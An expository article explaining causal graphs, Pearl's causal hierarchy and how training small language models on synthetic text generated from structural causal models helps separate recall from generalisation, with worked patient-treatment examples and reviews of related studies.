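# Synthetic training on causal graphs as a way to study what language models generalise from web-scale data

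## Language models, causal graphs and three kinds of causal question

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It learns most of its abilities from a vast body of writing, much of it from the web, and no one knows in detail what that writing contains. So when a model answers a question correctly, researchers often cannot tell whether the answer was in the training text or the model generalised from other text. To get around this, researchers can set up a small artificial world in which they know every cause and effect, generate text about it, leave out chosen facts or kinds of question, and train a small model on the rest. They can then compare the model's answers with the exact answers. The artificial world is usually a causal graph, so the method draws on the mathematics of cause and effect as well as on language modelling.

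### How a language model learns from text

Given a stretch of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The training procedure, called next-token prediction, runs the model on real text and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so if "recovered" follows a certain opening 45 per cent of the time, the best probability to give it is 0.45. To produce text, a program samples one token from the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

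Pretraining is the long first round of training, which starts from random weights and uses a broad corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The difference matters in experiments because a pretrained model's training data may already have included the test material. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer (the standard network design for language models) with 67 million parameters from scratch, so that it had no earlier exposure to their causal rules. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model more than a hundred times larger.

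In in-context learning, a model adapts its output to facts or worked examples that a user puts in the prompt, without any change to its weights. The effect lasts as long as they stay in the prompt.

A model can answer correctly by recalling a training text or by generalising beyond it. In the strict test for recall, which *FictionalQA* (2025) adopts, the model sees the first part of a training passage and must complete the rest exactly. Each part is commonly 50 tokens long, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *FictionalQA* notes that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it, so a model that fails this test may still have learned something from the passage. Some passages are also predictable enough for a model to complete them without having memorised them,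 which is why *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses matched passages from outside the training data as a baseline. In the experiments that follow, generalisation means giving a right answer that no training text stated but that the training texts together implied.

### A causal graph and its mechanisms

Suppose half of the patients with an illness have a severe form and half have a mild form. Doctors treat severe cases far more often than mild ones. The treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in both groups, but severe patients start with a lower chance.

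| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of receiving treatment | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of recovery, untreated | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chance of recovery, treated | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Let Z be severity, X be treatment (1 if the patient receives it, 0 if not) and Y be recovery (1 or 0). The causal graph connects them with the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines "direct" relative to the variables chosen for the graph. If the treatment works only by lowering the amount of virus in the blood, a graph with a variable for the virus would have no arrow from X to Y.

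Severity is a confounder here, a common cause of treatment and recovery. It would make the two correlate even if the treatment did nothing.

The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal model (SCM) adds a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise. The noise stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as a patient's age or luck. To generate an artificial patient, a program draws the noise and runs the mechanisms in the order of the arrows, computing severity first, then treatment, then recovery.

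The explanations that follow rely mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the mechanisms are autonomous, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. The second is that variables without an arrow between them do not influence each other directly. As the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics*, drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, whose strength may be zero, whereas leaving one out rules it out. The patient graph has no arrow from recovery back to treatment, and no hidden common cause besides severity.

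### Reading independence off the graph

Some facts about correlation follow from the graph alone, whatever the numbers. They depend on how a path passes through its middle variable:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes from A to C through B. Fixing B (looking only at cases with the same value of B) blocks the path.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the common cause B makes A and C correlate. Fixing B blocks this path as well.
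- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is blocked to begin with, and fixing B, or anything B causes, opens it.

The collider is the structure that confuses people. Pearl illustrates it with two independent coin tosses. Once someone reports that at least one coin came up tails, the tosses are no longer independent, because a head on one coin now guarantees a tail on the other.

Two variables are d-separated given a set of fixed variables when that set blocks every path between them. They are then independent, given that set, in any data the SCM can generate. An open path allows a correlation but doesn't guarantee one, because the SCM's parameter values may happen to cancel it.

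In the patient graph, two paths join treatment and recovery, the arrow X → Y and the fork X ← Z → Y. Holding severity fixed blocks the fork, leaving only the effect of treatment. Recovery is a collider between treatment and severity. If a trial gave the treatment to a random half of patients, treatment and severity would be independent in the trial as a whole. But among those who recovered, 31 per cent of the treated patients would have had the severe form, compared with 22 per cent of the untreated. This link comes from looking only at patients who recovered, not from any effect of treatment on severity.

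### Association and intervention

Doctors treat nine in ten severe patients and one in ten mild ones, and the two groups are equally large, so nine in ten of the treated patients are severe. The recovery rates in the hospital's records are therefore:

- treated: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45
- untreated: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65

Treated patients recover less often than untreated patients, by 20 points, although the treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery by 20 points. The observed recovery rates are correct answers to a question of association: how likely is recovery, given that one observes a patient receiving treatment? This probability is written P(Y=1 | X=1). A language model trained on many such records, each stating treatment and outcome but not severity, would approach the observed rates, because predicting them minimises its penalty.

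An intervention sets a variable from outside. In Pearl's notation, do(X=1) means replacing the mechanism for treatment with the constant 1 and keeping every other mechanism. The arrow from severity to treatment disappears, because severity no longer has any say in who receives the drug. A randomised trial does this physically, with a coin flip in place of the doctor's judgement. The mix of patients is now the mix in the whole population:

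- treating everyone: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65
- treating no one: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45

The two numbers have changed places. Both calculations average the same four recovery rates and differ only in the weights. Association weights them by how common severity is among patients who in fact received (or missed) the treatment, intervention by how common it is among all patients:

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z)

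This is the adjustment formula. It is valid here because severity is the only confounder and appears in the records.

Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a drug that doctors give mostly to patients with a symptom that happens to indicate natural resistance to the disease. The survival rate is 0.74 among patients who take the drug and 0.32 among those who do not, but it would be 0.25 if everyone took the drug and 0.40 if no one did.

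### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened. For example, if a severely ill patient went untreated and did not recover, would she have recovered with the treatment?

The recovery rate for treated severe patients, 0.4, is not the answer. It describes severe patients in general, and her failure to recover is evidence about her in particular. Using that evidence requires the mechanism for recovery in full, noise included. Let each patient have a noise term U, uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y=1 when U falls below the recovery rate for that patient's severity and treatment. The calculation then goes as follows:

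1. Infer the noise from what happened. She was severe and untreated, with a recovery rate of 0.2, and did not recover, so her U lies somewhere between 0.2 and 1.
2. Set treatment to 1 and leave her U alone. Her recovery rate is now 0.4.
3. Run the mechanism again. She recovers if U lies between 0.2 and 0.4, which has probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

If the records leave out severity, the same steps give a different number, because the outcome is then evidence about severity as well as about the noise. About 23 per cent of the untreated patients who did not recover are severe. A mild patient in this group would have recovered under treatment with probability 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. Averaged over the mild and severe patients in the group, the probability of recovery under treatment is 0.57, still below the 0.65 expected if everyone were treated.

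The 0.25 depends on how U enters the mechanism, which recovery rates cannot confirm. If untreated severe patients still recover when U is below 0.2, but treated ones recover when U is above 0.6, the rates are still 0.2 and 0.4, and every hospital record and trial would look the same. But the patient's chance of having recovered under treatment is now 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and the treatment would harm the fifth of severe patients who recover without it.

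Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far such answers can vary. Their formulas for the case without confounding apply within the severe group and put the patient's probability between 0.25 and 0.5. If the treatment is also assumed to harm nobody, which they call monotonicity, the probability is exactly 0.25. With real data the range can be wide. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients. The probability that a cause was both necessary and sufficient for the outcome could only be narrowed to between 0 and 0.237, or to between 0 and 0.168 after splitting the patients by background characteristics.

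### What each kind of data leaves open

Questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals form a hierarchy. Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, and anyone who can answer questions about interventions can answer those about association by considering the case where nobody intervenes. But observational data, which are samples from a system that nobody has interfered with, are generally not enough to determine what an intervention would do. Interventional data, which are samples taken after someone has set a variable, are generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions.

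Reversing one arrow in the patient example, so that treatment affects severity, shows the gap between association and intervention. In the new SCM, half of patients receive the treatment at random. Nine in ten treated patients become severely ill, compared with one in ten untreated patients, and the recovery rates stay as in the table. This SCM generates the same distribution of severity, treatment and recovery as the original, but treating everyone yields a recovery rate of 0.45, compared with 0.65 in the original. More records would not distinguish the two SCMs, because both give every possible record the same probability.

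Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of SCMs to show that interventional data may not settle a counterfactual question. In the first, treatment and survival are independent coin flips. In the second, half of patients survive only with the treatment and half only without it. A randomised trial would find 50 per cent survival in both arms under either model. But for a patient who took the treatment and died, the probability that they would have survived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

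Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, if one draws an SCM at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that lower-level data are enough to answer all questions at a higher level is zero. There are no exceptions for the step from observation to intervention, but there are some for counterfactuals. If Y simply copies X, for example, experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question.

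The theorem applies only to inference from data alone. If we also assume the causal graph, we can use the adjustment formula to get the correct answer, 0.65, from the hospital records. But that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the records. Pearl (2018) points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a graph with these same three arrows has no testable implications in observational data, because it joins every pair of variables. (He also concluded that systems trained only to predict observed data stay at the level of association, but other researchers dispute this.) An experimenter who writes the SCM knows the mechanisms and the noise, so she can compute the right answer to all three kinds of question, including those that no data on real patients could settle.

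## Why web-scale training data cannot show what a model generalised

With text from the web, a researcher has no SCM from which to compute the right answers and no full knowledge of what the model read. The case for training on synthetic text instead rests on four claims about web corpora:

- They are too large, or too secret, to search for every paraphrase of an answer.
- Nobody knows the process that produced the text, so many questions have no exact right answer.
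- Features of the text vary together, so a correlation between one feature and a model's accuracy may really be due to another.
- Researchers can rarely repeat a full pretraining run with one feature changed.

Each of these obstacles has exceptions. Some developers publish their corpora, some questions have exact answers, and researchers can repeat part of a large training run or all of a small one. But even in studies that take advantage of these exceptions, recall is hard to separate from generalisation.

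### Searching for the answers

The usual way to measure generalisation is to keep the test questions out of the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is no longer realistic with trillions of tokens. Benchmarks, the standard test sets, leak into the training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers filter for it mostly by looking for shared strings of words, which misses paraphrases.

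In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test question but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Together, the standard filters they tried removed 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP ones. The search covered all the fine-tuning data but only 1 per cent of the pretraining text, so it could not show that a problem had no duplicates.

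Duplicates also raise scores on questions that have no duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent on both halves. At a contamination rate estimated from the real corpus, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half without duplicates than after clean fine-tuning. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because scores on a related benchmark stayed flat. That evidence is weaker, because Olmo 3 was already near chance on the related benchmark, and duplicates of MBPP did raise its score on a different set of coding problems, from 55 to 67 per cent.

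Causal statements are even harder to search for. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) points out that searching by wording misses paraphrases, while searching by meaning fails to separate statements that swap cause and effect. Meaning-based search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The embeddings of "Smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum.

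### Questions with no exact answer

Unlike arithmetic problems, causal questions about the world often have no exact answer. Whether rain causes flooding, for example, depends on how heavy the rain is and how good the drains are. Feng and colleagues tested OLMo-7b-Instruct, an earlier open model, on about 100 causal relations from CauseNet, a database of causal claims taken from the web. Its answers agreed with 89 per cent of the relations when the prompt gave no context, 99 per cent when it described a favourable situation and 62 per cent when it described an unfavourable one. It is hard to say which of these figures is too high, because the question without context doesn't specify the conditions.

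Web text can contradict settled facts. Feng and colleagues found "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times in Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, and the reverse 99 times. A model that predicts this text well should give the false sentence some probability. To tell whether a model has learned badly or has learned faithfully from flawed text, one must compare its answer with the ideal predictor's, which is the best possible answer given the training distribution and the prompt. An experimenter who wrote the SCM and the rules for turning it into text can compute that ideal answer, but nobody can compute it for the web.

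### Counting causal statements

Feng and colleagues used their counts to test whether models do better on causal relations that their training text states more often. They grouped relations by frequency and compared the groups' average accuracy. When models had to decide which of two variables causes the other, if either does, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85 for OLMo and 0.40 for BLOOM, another open model. Correlations between group averages can be high even when accuracy on individual relations varies a lot. Frequent relations also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, a famous cause of a famous disease is explained more and described in more familiar words.

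To isolate the effect of frequency, Feng and colleagues invented 100 relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each statement 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into a sample of Dolma documents and fine-tuned OLMo on the result. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions. In a further test, they included each correct statement 1,000 times and varied the number of reversed statements. The model gave the correct answer less often as the number of reversed statements increased.

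This is much better evidence that repetition matters, because no other text mentioned these words. (Later experiments add whole synthetic documents to real corpora in a similar way.) But the evidence comes from fine-tuning, and a model may learn differently in pretraining. The experiment also tests recall, since the inserted text stated each relation outright, so it doesn't show whether the model could work out a relation that the text only implied.

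Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the effect of frequency without any new training. They studied models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word. For example, BERT might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with a place simply because it often appears with Obama, whatever the sentence is about. They drew a causal graph of how facts, word counts and wording lead to a prediction, and applied the adjustment formula to it. They estimated that being the word most often found with the subject made an answer 18.5 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's choice, while having the exact sentence in the training data made it only 3 points more likely. For a version of RoBERTa, a similar model, that they trained themselves, the effect of being the most frequent word was only 5.8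 points.

These estimates are causal only if the graph is right and includes every common cause of the word counts and the predictions. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. As with the hospital records, the data cannot confirm the graph.

### Removing text and training again

The more direct method is to change the data and retrain. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rewriting History* without repeating a whole pretraining run. They take a saved intermediate version of a model, edit the documents that come next in its training data and resume training. In one case study, they broke up co-occurrences of a fact's subject and object, such as "France" and "Paris". They conclude that existing methods of finding relevant documents, by co-occurrence or by text retrieval, do not fully explain what a model learns. Their approach is affordable, but it changes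 only one stretch of training, and the saved model has already learned from the earlier data.

Deleting text also shrinks the corpus, which might itself harm a model. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this in an experiment on Persian web text. Besides three versions of the corpus with facts removed, it includes a control version that loses a similar amount of random text but keeps every sentence naming the people or things those facts are about.

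Researchers can train small models from scratch. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-type model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose subject and object appeared together at least ten times. The model knew roughly 660 of them. They then deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the object, as well as sentences that mentioned only one of them if its name was not too common. A second model, trained on the remaining text, failed on only 261 of the facts that the first model knew.

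The second model still got about 400 facts right after the researchers removed the sentences that seemed to teach them. It may have inferred these facts from related text. It may have read them in sentences that the filter missed, because it relied on a list of alternative names. Or the model may have guessed correctly, since the test was multiple choice. The researchers can't tell from this experiment which explanation applies, even though they had the whole corpus and retrained the model in full.

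The deletions also had the side effect of improving some answers, which Sindlinger and colleagues attributed to the loss of competing options. For instance, with "Warsaw" gone from the text, "Prague" could become the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. It is hard to remove one fact from natural text without affecting others.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a model trained again without a given document, but without the retraining. For a training document z and a test answer z′, the score is

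influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the prediction penalty, and its gradient ∇L is how the penalty changes with each weight. The score is high when adjusting the weights to predict the document better would also make the answer more likely. The Hessian, H, corrects for how the average training penalty curves around the current weights. H is far too big to compute for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

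Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. They almost never contained the answer to the mathematical questions, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one calculation of a slope tended to influence others, and the top documents often explained the method in formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents rather than retrieving stored solutions.

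This is some of the best evidence of generalisation in models trained on real corpora, but it depends on the scores being right. Sindlinger and colleagues could check the scores in their small models because they knew which sentences they had removed and which abilities had disappeared as a result. They used only cases where the second model had lost the ability. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the relevant set. For facts, the best figures were 35 per cent with one corpus and 26 per cent with Wikipedia. With the most reliable method overall, only 19 per cent of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned both the subject and the object, while 66 per cent mentioned just one.

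Some of those sentences may well have helped the model, so a low figure doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effect of actually removing or reweighting the data. Tracing seems most useful for choosing which documents to test in a retraining experiment. It is also limited to the documents searched. Ruis and colleagues scored 2.5 billion tokens, a sample of the pretraining data, so they would have missed an answer elsewhere in the corpus.

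### The causal parrots argument

The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observational data alone generally cannot settle what an intervention would do. Yet language models answer many questions about interventions correctly. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is because the text they are trained on already contains the answers. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many places, or by reading the Wikipedia article. Similarly, no number of hospital records could show that treating everyone would lead to 65 per cent recovery, but one sentence reporting a randomised trial could.

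Zečević and colleagues formalise this with a "meta SCM", an SCM whose variables encode causal facts about another SCM. Samples from the meta SCM are ordinary observational data, but they contain answers to interventional questions about the other SCM. They conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer only when the answer was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. The model would then be a "causal parrot", repeating causal facts it cannot derive.

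The researchers say a proof would have to identify the meta SCM behind the training text, show that the causal facts in it are the answers that minimise the training error, and show that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or close to it, and tested only the third. On 20 questions about causal chains (if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?), GPT-3 got 45 per cent right and GPT-4 got all of them right. However, the researchers could not find out whether GPT-4 had trained on the questions. Some were in an earlier version of the paper that was online before OpenAI trained GPT-4, and the researchers had also sent their questions through OpenAI's interface.

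GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. Unless these questions had leaked too, it could not have read that a Quab causes anything, but it could have read the general rule that causes form chains. Its answers are evidence against the conjecture if applying such a rule is different from reciting a fact, but the conjecture leaves this unclear. If the two are the same, almost no correct answer could be evidence against the conjecture. Feng and colleagues' counts fit the idea that models often repeat what they have read, but not the stronger claim that they can do nothing else. Experiments with synthetic text can test the stronger claim, because the experimenter decides which causal facts the text states.

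### Replacing the names

Researchers who cannot control the training text can still change the test questions. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced meaningful variable names with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. Their main test was CLadder, a benchmark of yes/no questions generated from SCMs. Each question gives the probabilities needed to answer it, so a model that reasons from them should do equally well with either set of names. They also used CRASS and e-CARE, two multiple-choice tests of everyday causal reasoning. They tested five models with up to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion or more.

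| Test | Models | Accuracy with original names (%) | Accuracy with placeholders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, association | 5 smaller | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| CLadder, intervention | 5 smaller | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| CLadder, counterfactual | 5 smaller | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| CLadder, intervention | 9 larger | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| CRASS | 9 larger | 91.6 | 62.0 |
| e-CARE | 9 larger | 81.1 | 63.0 |

Meaningful names improve accuracy. The drop on CLadder was also largest for topics on which people have strong causal beliefs, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking, while accuracy on questions about water rose. Yu and Zhou infer that models rely on remembered associations between familiar words and show little evidence of reasoning from causal structure.

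Other explanations also fit their data. They argue that placeholders do not simply make every question harder, because accuracy did not fall on questions of association or on CLadder questions whose variables already had nonsense names. But the smaller models were near chance on both, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen. On the nonsense questions about interventions, one model answered "no" every time.

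The replacement can also damage the question. In one of Yu and Zhou's three printed examples, the text gives probabilities for people who "drink coffee" and then asks whether "X₂ coffee" increases the chance of an alarm. The reader has to guess that X₂ means drinking. In another, the original asks about freckles, but the new version asks about the placeholder for "treatment". These examples may not be typical, because Yu and Zhou chose them for the largest falls in the model's confidence, but a careful human could get them wrong too. On CRASS and e-CARE, the procedure replaces every noun, which removes knowledge that the questions are meant to draw on, so the large drops there are weak evidence of whether a model can reason from a causal structure it has been given.

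Most of the models also had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it answers, lost 3 points on CLadder, 16 on CRASS and 15 on e-CARE, while the other large models lost an average of 7, 30 and 18. However, about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's outputs contained no usable answer. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 72 per cent on the placeholder questions after seeing five solved examples, compared with 64 per cent on the original questions without examples.

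When a test question uses familiar names, a web-trained model can draw on anything its training data said about them, and replacing the names with placeholders makes the question unlike most of that data. A model trained from scratch on text about invented variables avoids both problems, because the test uses the same names as the training text, which contains only what the experimenter wrote about them.

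## Building a corpus from a causal graph and choosing what to hold out

To train a model on an invented world, an experimenter has to write an SCM, turn samples from it into text and decide what to leave out. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) describes a complete procedure. Other experiments change some of its steps, usually to answer a different kind of question.

### From graph to text

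The first step is to sample a graph. Prystawski and colleagues create 100 variables and add 100 arrows between random pairs, redrawing any arrow that would close a loop. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use graphs of ten variables. They start with a random number of variables that have no causes and add the rest one at a time, with one or two causes each. Then they shuffle the names so that a variable's place in the graph can't be inferred from its number.

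The next step is to choose the mechanisms. For yes/no variables, a mechanism can be a table like the recovery rates in the patient example, with one probability for each combination of the direct causes' values. Lu and colleagues draw each probability uniformly between 0 and 1. Prystawski and colleagues draw from a Beta(1/5, 1/5) distribution, which mostly gives values near 0 and 1, so many causes are strong. If causes were weak, the chance of Y given X would hardly differ from the overall frequency of Y, and a model that learned only frequencies would score well.

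For counterfactuals, the experimenter must also choose how the noise enters. Lu and colleagues give each row of the table its own independent noise. The severely ill patient who went untreated and did not recover would then have recovered under treatment with probability 0.4, because her outcome without treatment is independent of the noise that applies under treatment. The two mechanisms considered earlier gave 0.25 and 0.5, so the correct answer depends on this choice.

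Running the mechanisms once, from causes to effects, produces one complete case, but a document usually shows only part of it, which the observation distribution determines. In the main condition of Prystawski and colleagues, a document covers a random variable and its neighbours in the graph, and the program drops each of these with probability 0.2. It writes the remaining variables in random order, one per line, in the form "X42=1", and a heading names the last one as the target. An experimenter can also rewrite the values as natural prose, but this gives them less control.

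From the pairs of variables in each graph with no arrow between them, Prystawski and colleagues select the 50 with the strongest statistical dependence. They hold out a random 25 and keep the other 25 for comparison. If both variables in a held-out pair would appear in a document, the program removes one before writing it. Of 100 graphs, they use the ten whose held-out pairs have the strongest dependence.

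For each graph they generate a million documents and train a transformer with about 33 million parameters from random weights. To test the model, they give it a prompt that names the target, states the value of the other variable and stops where the target's value should go. They then take the squared difference between the probability the model assigns to a 1 and the exact probability. Each held-out pair yields four questions (two directions, two values), for a total of 1,000 across the ten graphs.

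In the patient example, with Z for severity, X for treatment and Y for recovery, a few documents might look like this, with one document per line to save space:

```
target: Y   Z=1  X=1  Y=0
target: X   Y=1  Z=0  X=0
target: Y   X=1  Y=0
target: Z   X=0  Z=0
```

The first document describes a severely ill patient who received the treatment and did not recover. The third could describe the same patient with the severity left out. In a large corpus of this kind, Y=1 follows "Z=1 X=1" 40 per cent of the time and "X=1" alone 45 per cent of the time, so an ideal predictor would give Y=1 those probabilities after the two prompts. A model that ignored treatment would give the overall recovery rate, 0.55, for both X=1 and X=0, and would be off by 10 percentage points each time. To include interventions, the experimenter adds documents such as "do(X=1) Z=1 Y=0", which she samples after replacing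 the mechanism for treatment.

### What to hold out

Holding out a pair of variables, so that no document mentions both, tests whether a model can combine relations. The corpus might mention A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A model that gives the right probability of C given A cannot have copied it from a document, so it must have derived it through B or in an equivalent way. This probability describes only an association, so getting it right doesn't show that the model can distinguish causation from correlation.

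Leaving a causal link out of the training data tests whether a model can discover it from new evidence. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent on records of an expert who experiments on five variables, A to E, and then tries to maximise one of them. Every episode has a new graph. In training, D never causes E, even indirectly, although a confounder may make the two correlate. In the tests, E depends mainly on D or on a path through D. The agent has separate inputs and actions for each variable, so what it has learned about A and B doesn't automatically carry over to D and E. To succeed, it must rely more on the experiments in the current episode than on what it learned in training about which variables usually matter.

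An experimenter can also hold out a type of question. In the patient world, she could train a model on ordinary records and then ask about do(X=1). The corpus would still have to include interventions on other variables or in other systems, because the model can't learn what "do" means if it never appears in the training text. A right answer would then show that the model can apply the idea of intervention to a system it has only observed.

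Lu and colleagues test a related ability by fine-tuning models on one type of question (association, intervention or counterfactual) and testing them on another. Their test SCMs are also new, but each prompt describes the whole SCM, so the models don't have to learn the system. This usually makes association questions harder than intervention questions, because reasoning back from an observation to its causes takes more steps than fixing a value. The models were also pretrained on text that may well discuss interventions, so the tested question type was new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

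Larger or differently shaped graphs test whether a procedure works beyond the graphs used in training. But the number of variables can be a poor measure of difficulty. Lu and colleagues group their questions by how many variables affect the answer, because some intervention questions on their ten-variable graphs involve only one or two. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained a model on graphs of 5 to 12 variables and tested it on 20 graphs of 13 to 16 variables. The model gave readable answers for 16 of the 20 graphs and got the direction of the effect right in 12. But the prompts listed the results of several interventions on the same cause, so the model could answer by interpolating between them, without using the rest of the graph. The result is therefore weak evidence that it can reason over larger graphs.

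Testing a model on new symbols shows whether the rule it learned depends on particular names. In a second experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used ten variables, of which five mattered in each episode, and kept some sets of five out of training, which tests new combinations of familiar symbols. A stricter test uses new names, which should be made of familiar tokens. The weights for a token absent from training stay close to their random starting values, so a model could fail on that token even if it had learned the rule. A model that passes with new names has learned something more general than facts about particular variables such as X17, though it may still depend on the format of the documents.

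### Whether the data determine the answer

A question is identifiable if every SCM that fits the data and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. If it is not identifiable, a language model can learn everything in the corpus and still answer wrongly.

When the patient records include severity and the graph is known, the adjustment formula gives the correct treatment effect, +20 points. If every document omits severity, the records still show that half of the patients received the treatment and that 45 per cent of these recovered, which is 22.5 per cent of all patients. But they don't show how many of the untreated half would have recovered with the treatment. It could be none or all of them, so recovery under do(X=1) could be anywhere from 0.225 to 0.725. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.325 to 0.825 under do(X=0), so the effect could be anything from −60 to +40 points. A model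 that answers 0.45 for do(X=1) is wrong about the patient SCM, but the documents don't contain the information needed to correct it.

Held-out pairs need the same check. Suppose the documents show severity with treatment and treatment with recovery, but never severity with recovery. A model reasoning through treatment would calculate a recovery probability for severe patients of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.47. The true figure is 0.38, because severity also affects recovery directly. If the graph were the chain Z → X → Y, with the same frequencies for the pairs shown, the documents would look the same and 0.47 would be correct. This is why Prystawski and colleagues hold out only pairs with no arrow between them, which other variables can d-separate. Even then, documents that never show two variables together cannot rule out an arrow between them, so the model's estimate depends on the assumption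 that there is none.

Even when the documents record severity, the model needs some information about the graph to rule out an arrow from treatment to severity. That information can come from the prompt, as in Lu and colleagues' work, or from training on many SCMs, some more common than others.

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, take the second route, with tables of numbers instead of text. They sample millions of SCMs. For each one they generate observational records and the outcomes of some interventions, and they train a transformer to predict the outcomes from the records. It never sees the graph. *Do-PFN* is a prior-data fitted network, a model trained on synthetic datasets to make predictions about new ones. The ideal prediction for such a network, as *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) explains, is an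 average over the SCMs in the training distribution, weighted by how probable each one is given the records:

P(y | do(x), D) = Σ_ψ P(y | do(x), ψ) P(ψ | D)

Here ψ is an SCM and D is the set of records. (With continuous parameters, the sum becomes an integral.)

Suppose the training distribution contains two equally common SCMs. One is the patient SCM with severity hidden, and the other has no confounder and a treatment that lowers recovery from 0.65 to 0.45. Both generate the same distribution of treatment and recovery records, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. Under do(X=1), the probability of recovery is 0.65 in the first and 0.45 in the second, so the ideal answer is the average, 0.55. If an experimenter scored the model against the SCM that produced the records, even the ideal predictor would always be wrong by 10 percentage points. If nine in ten training cases came from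 the patient SCM, the ideal answer would be 0.63. The ideal answer therefore depends on the training mixture as well as the records in the prompt.

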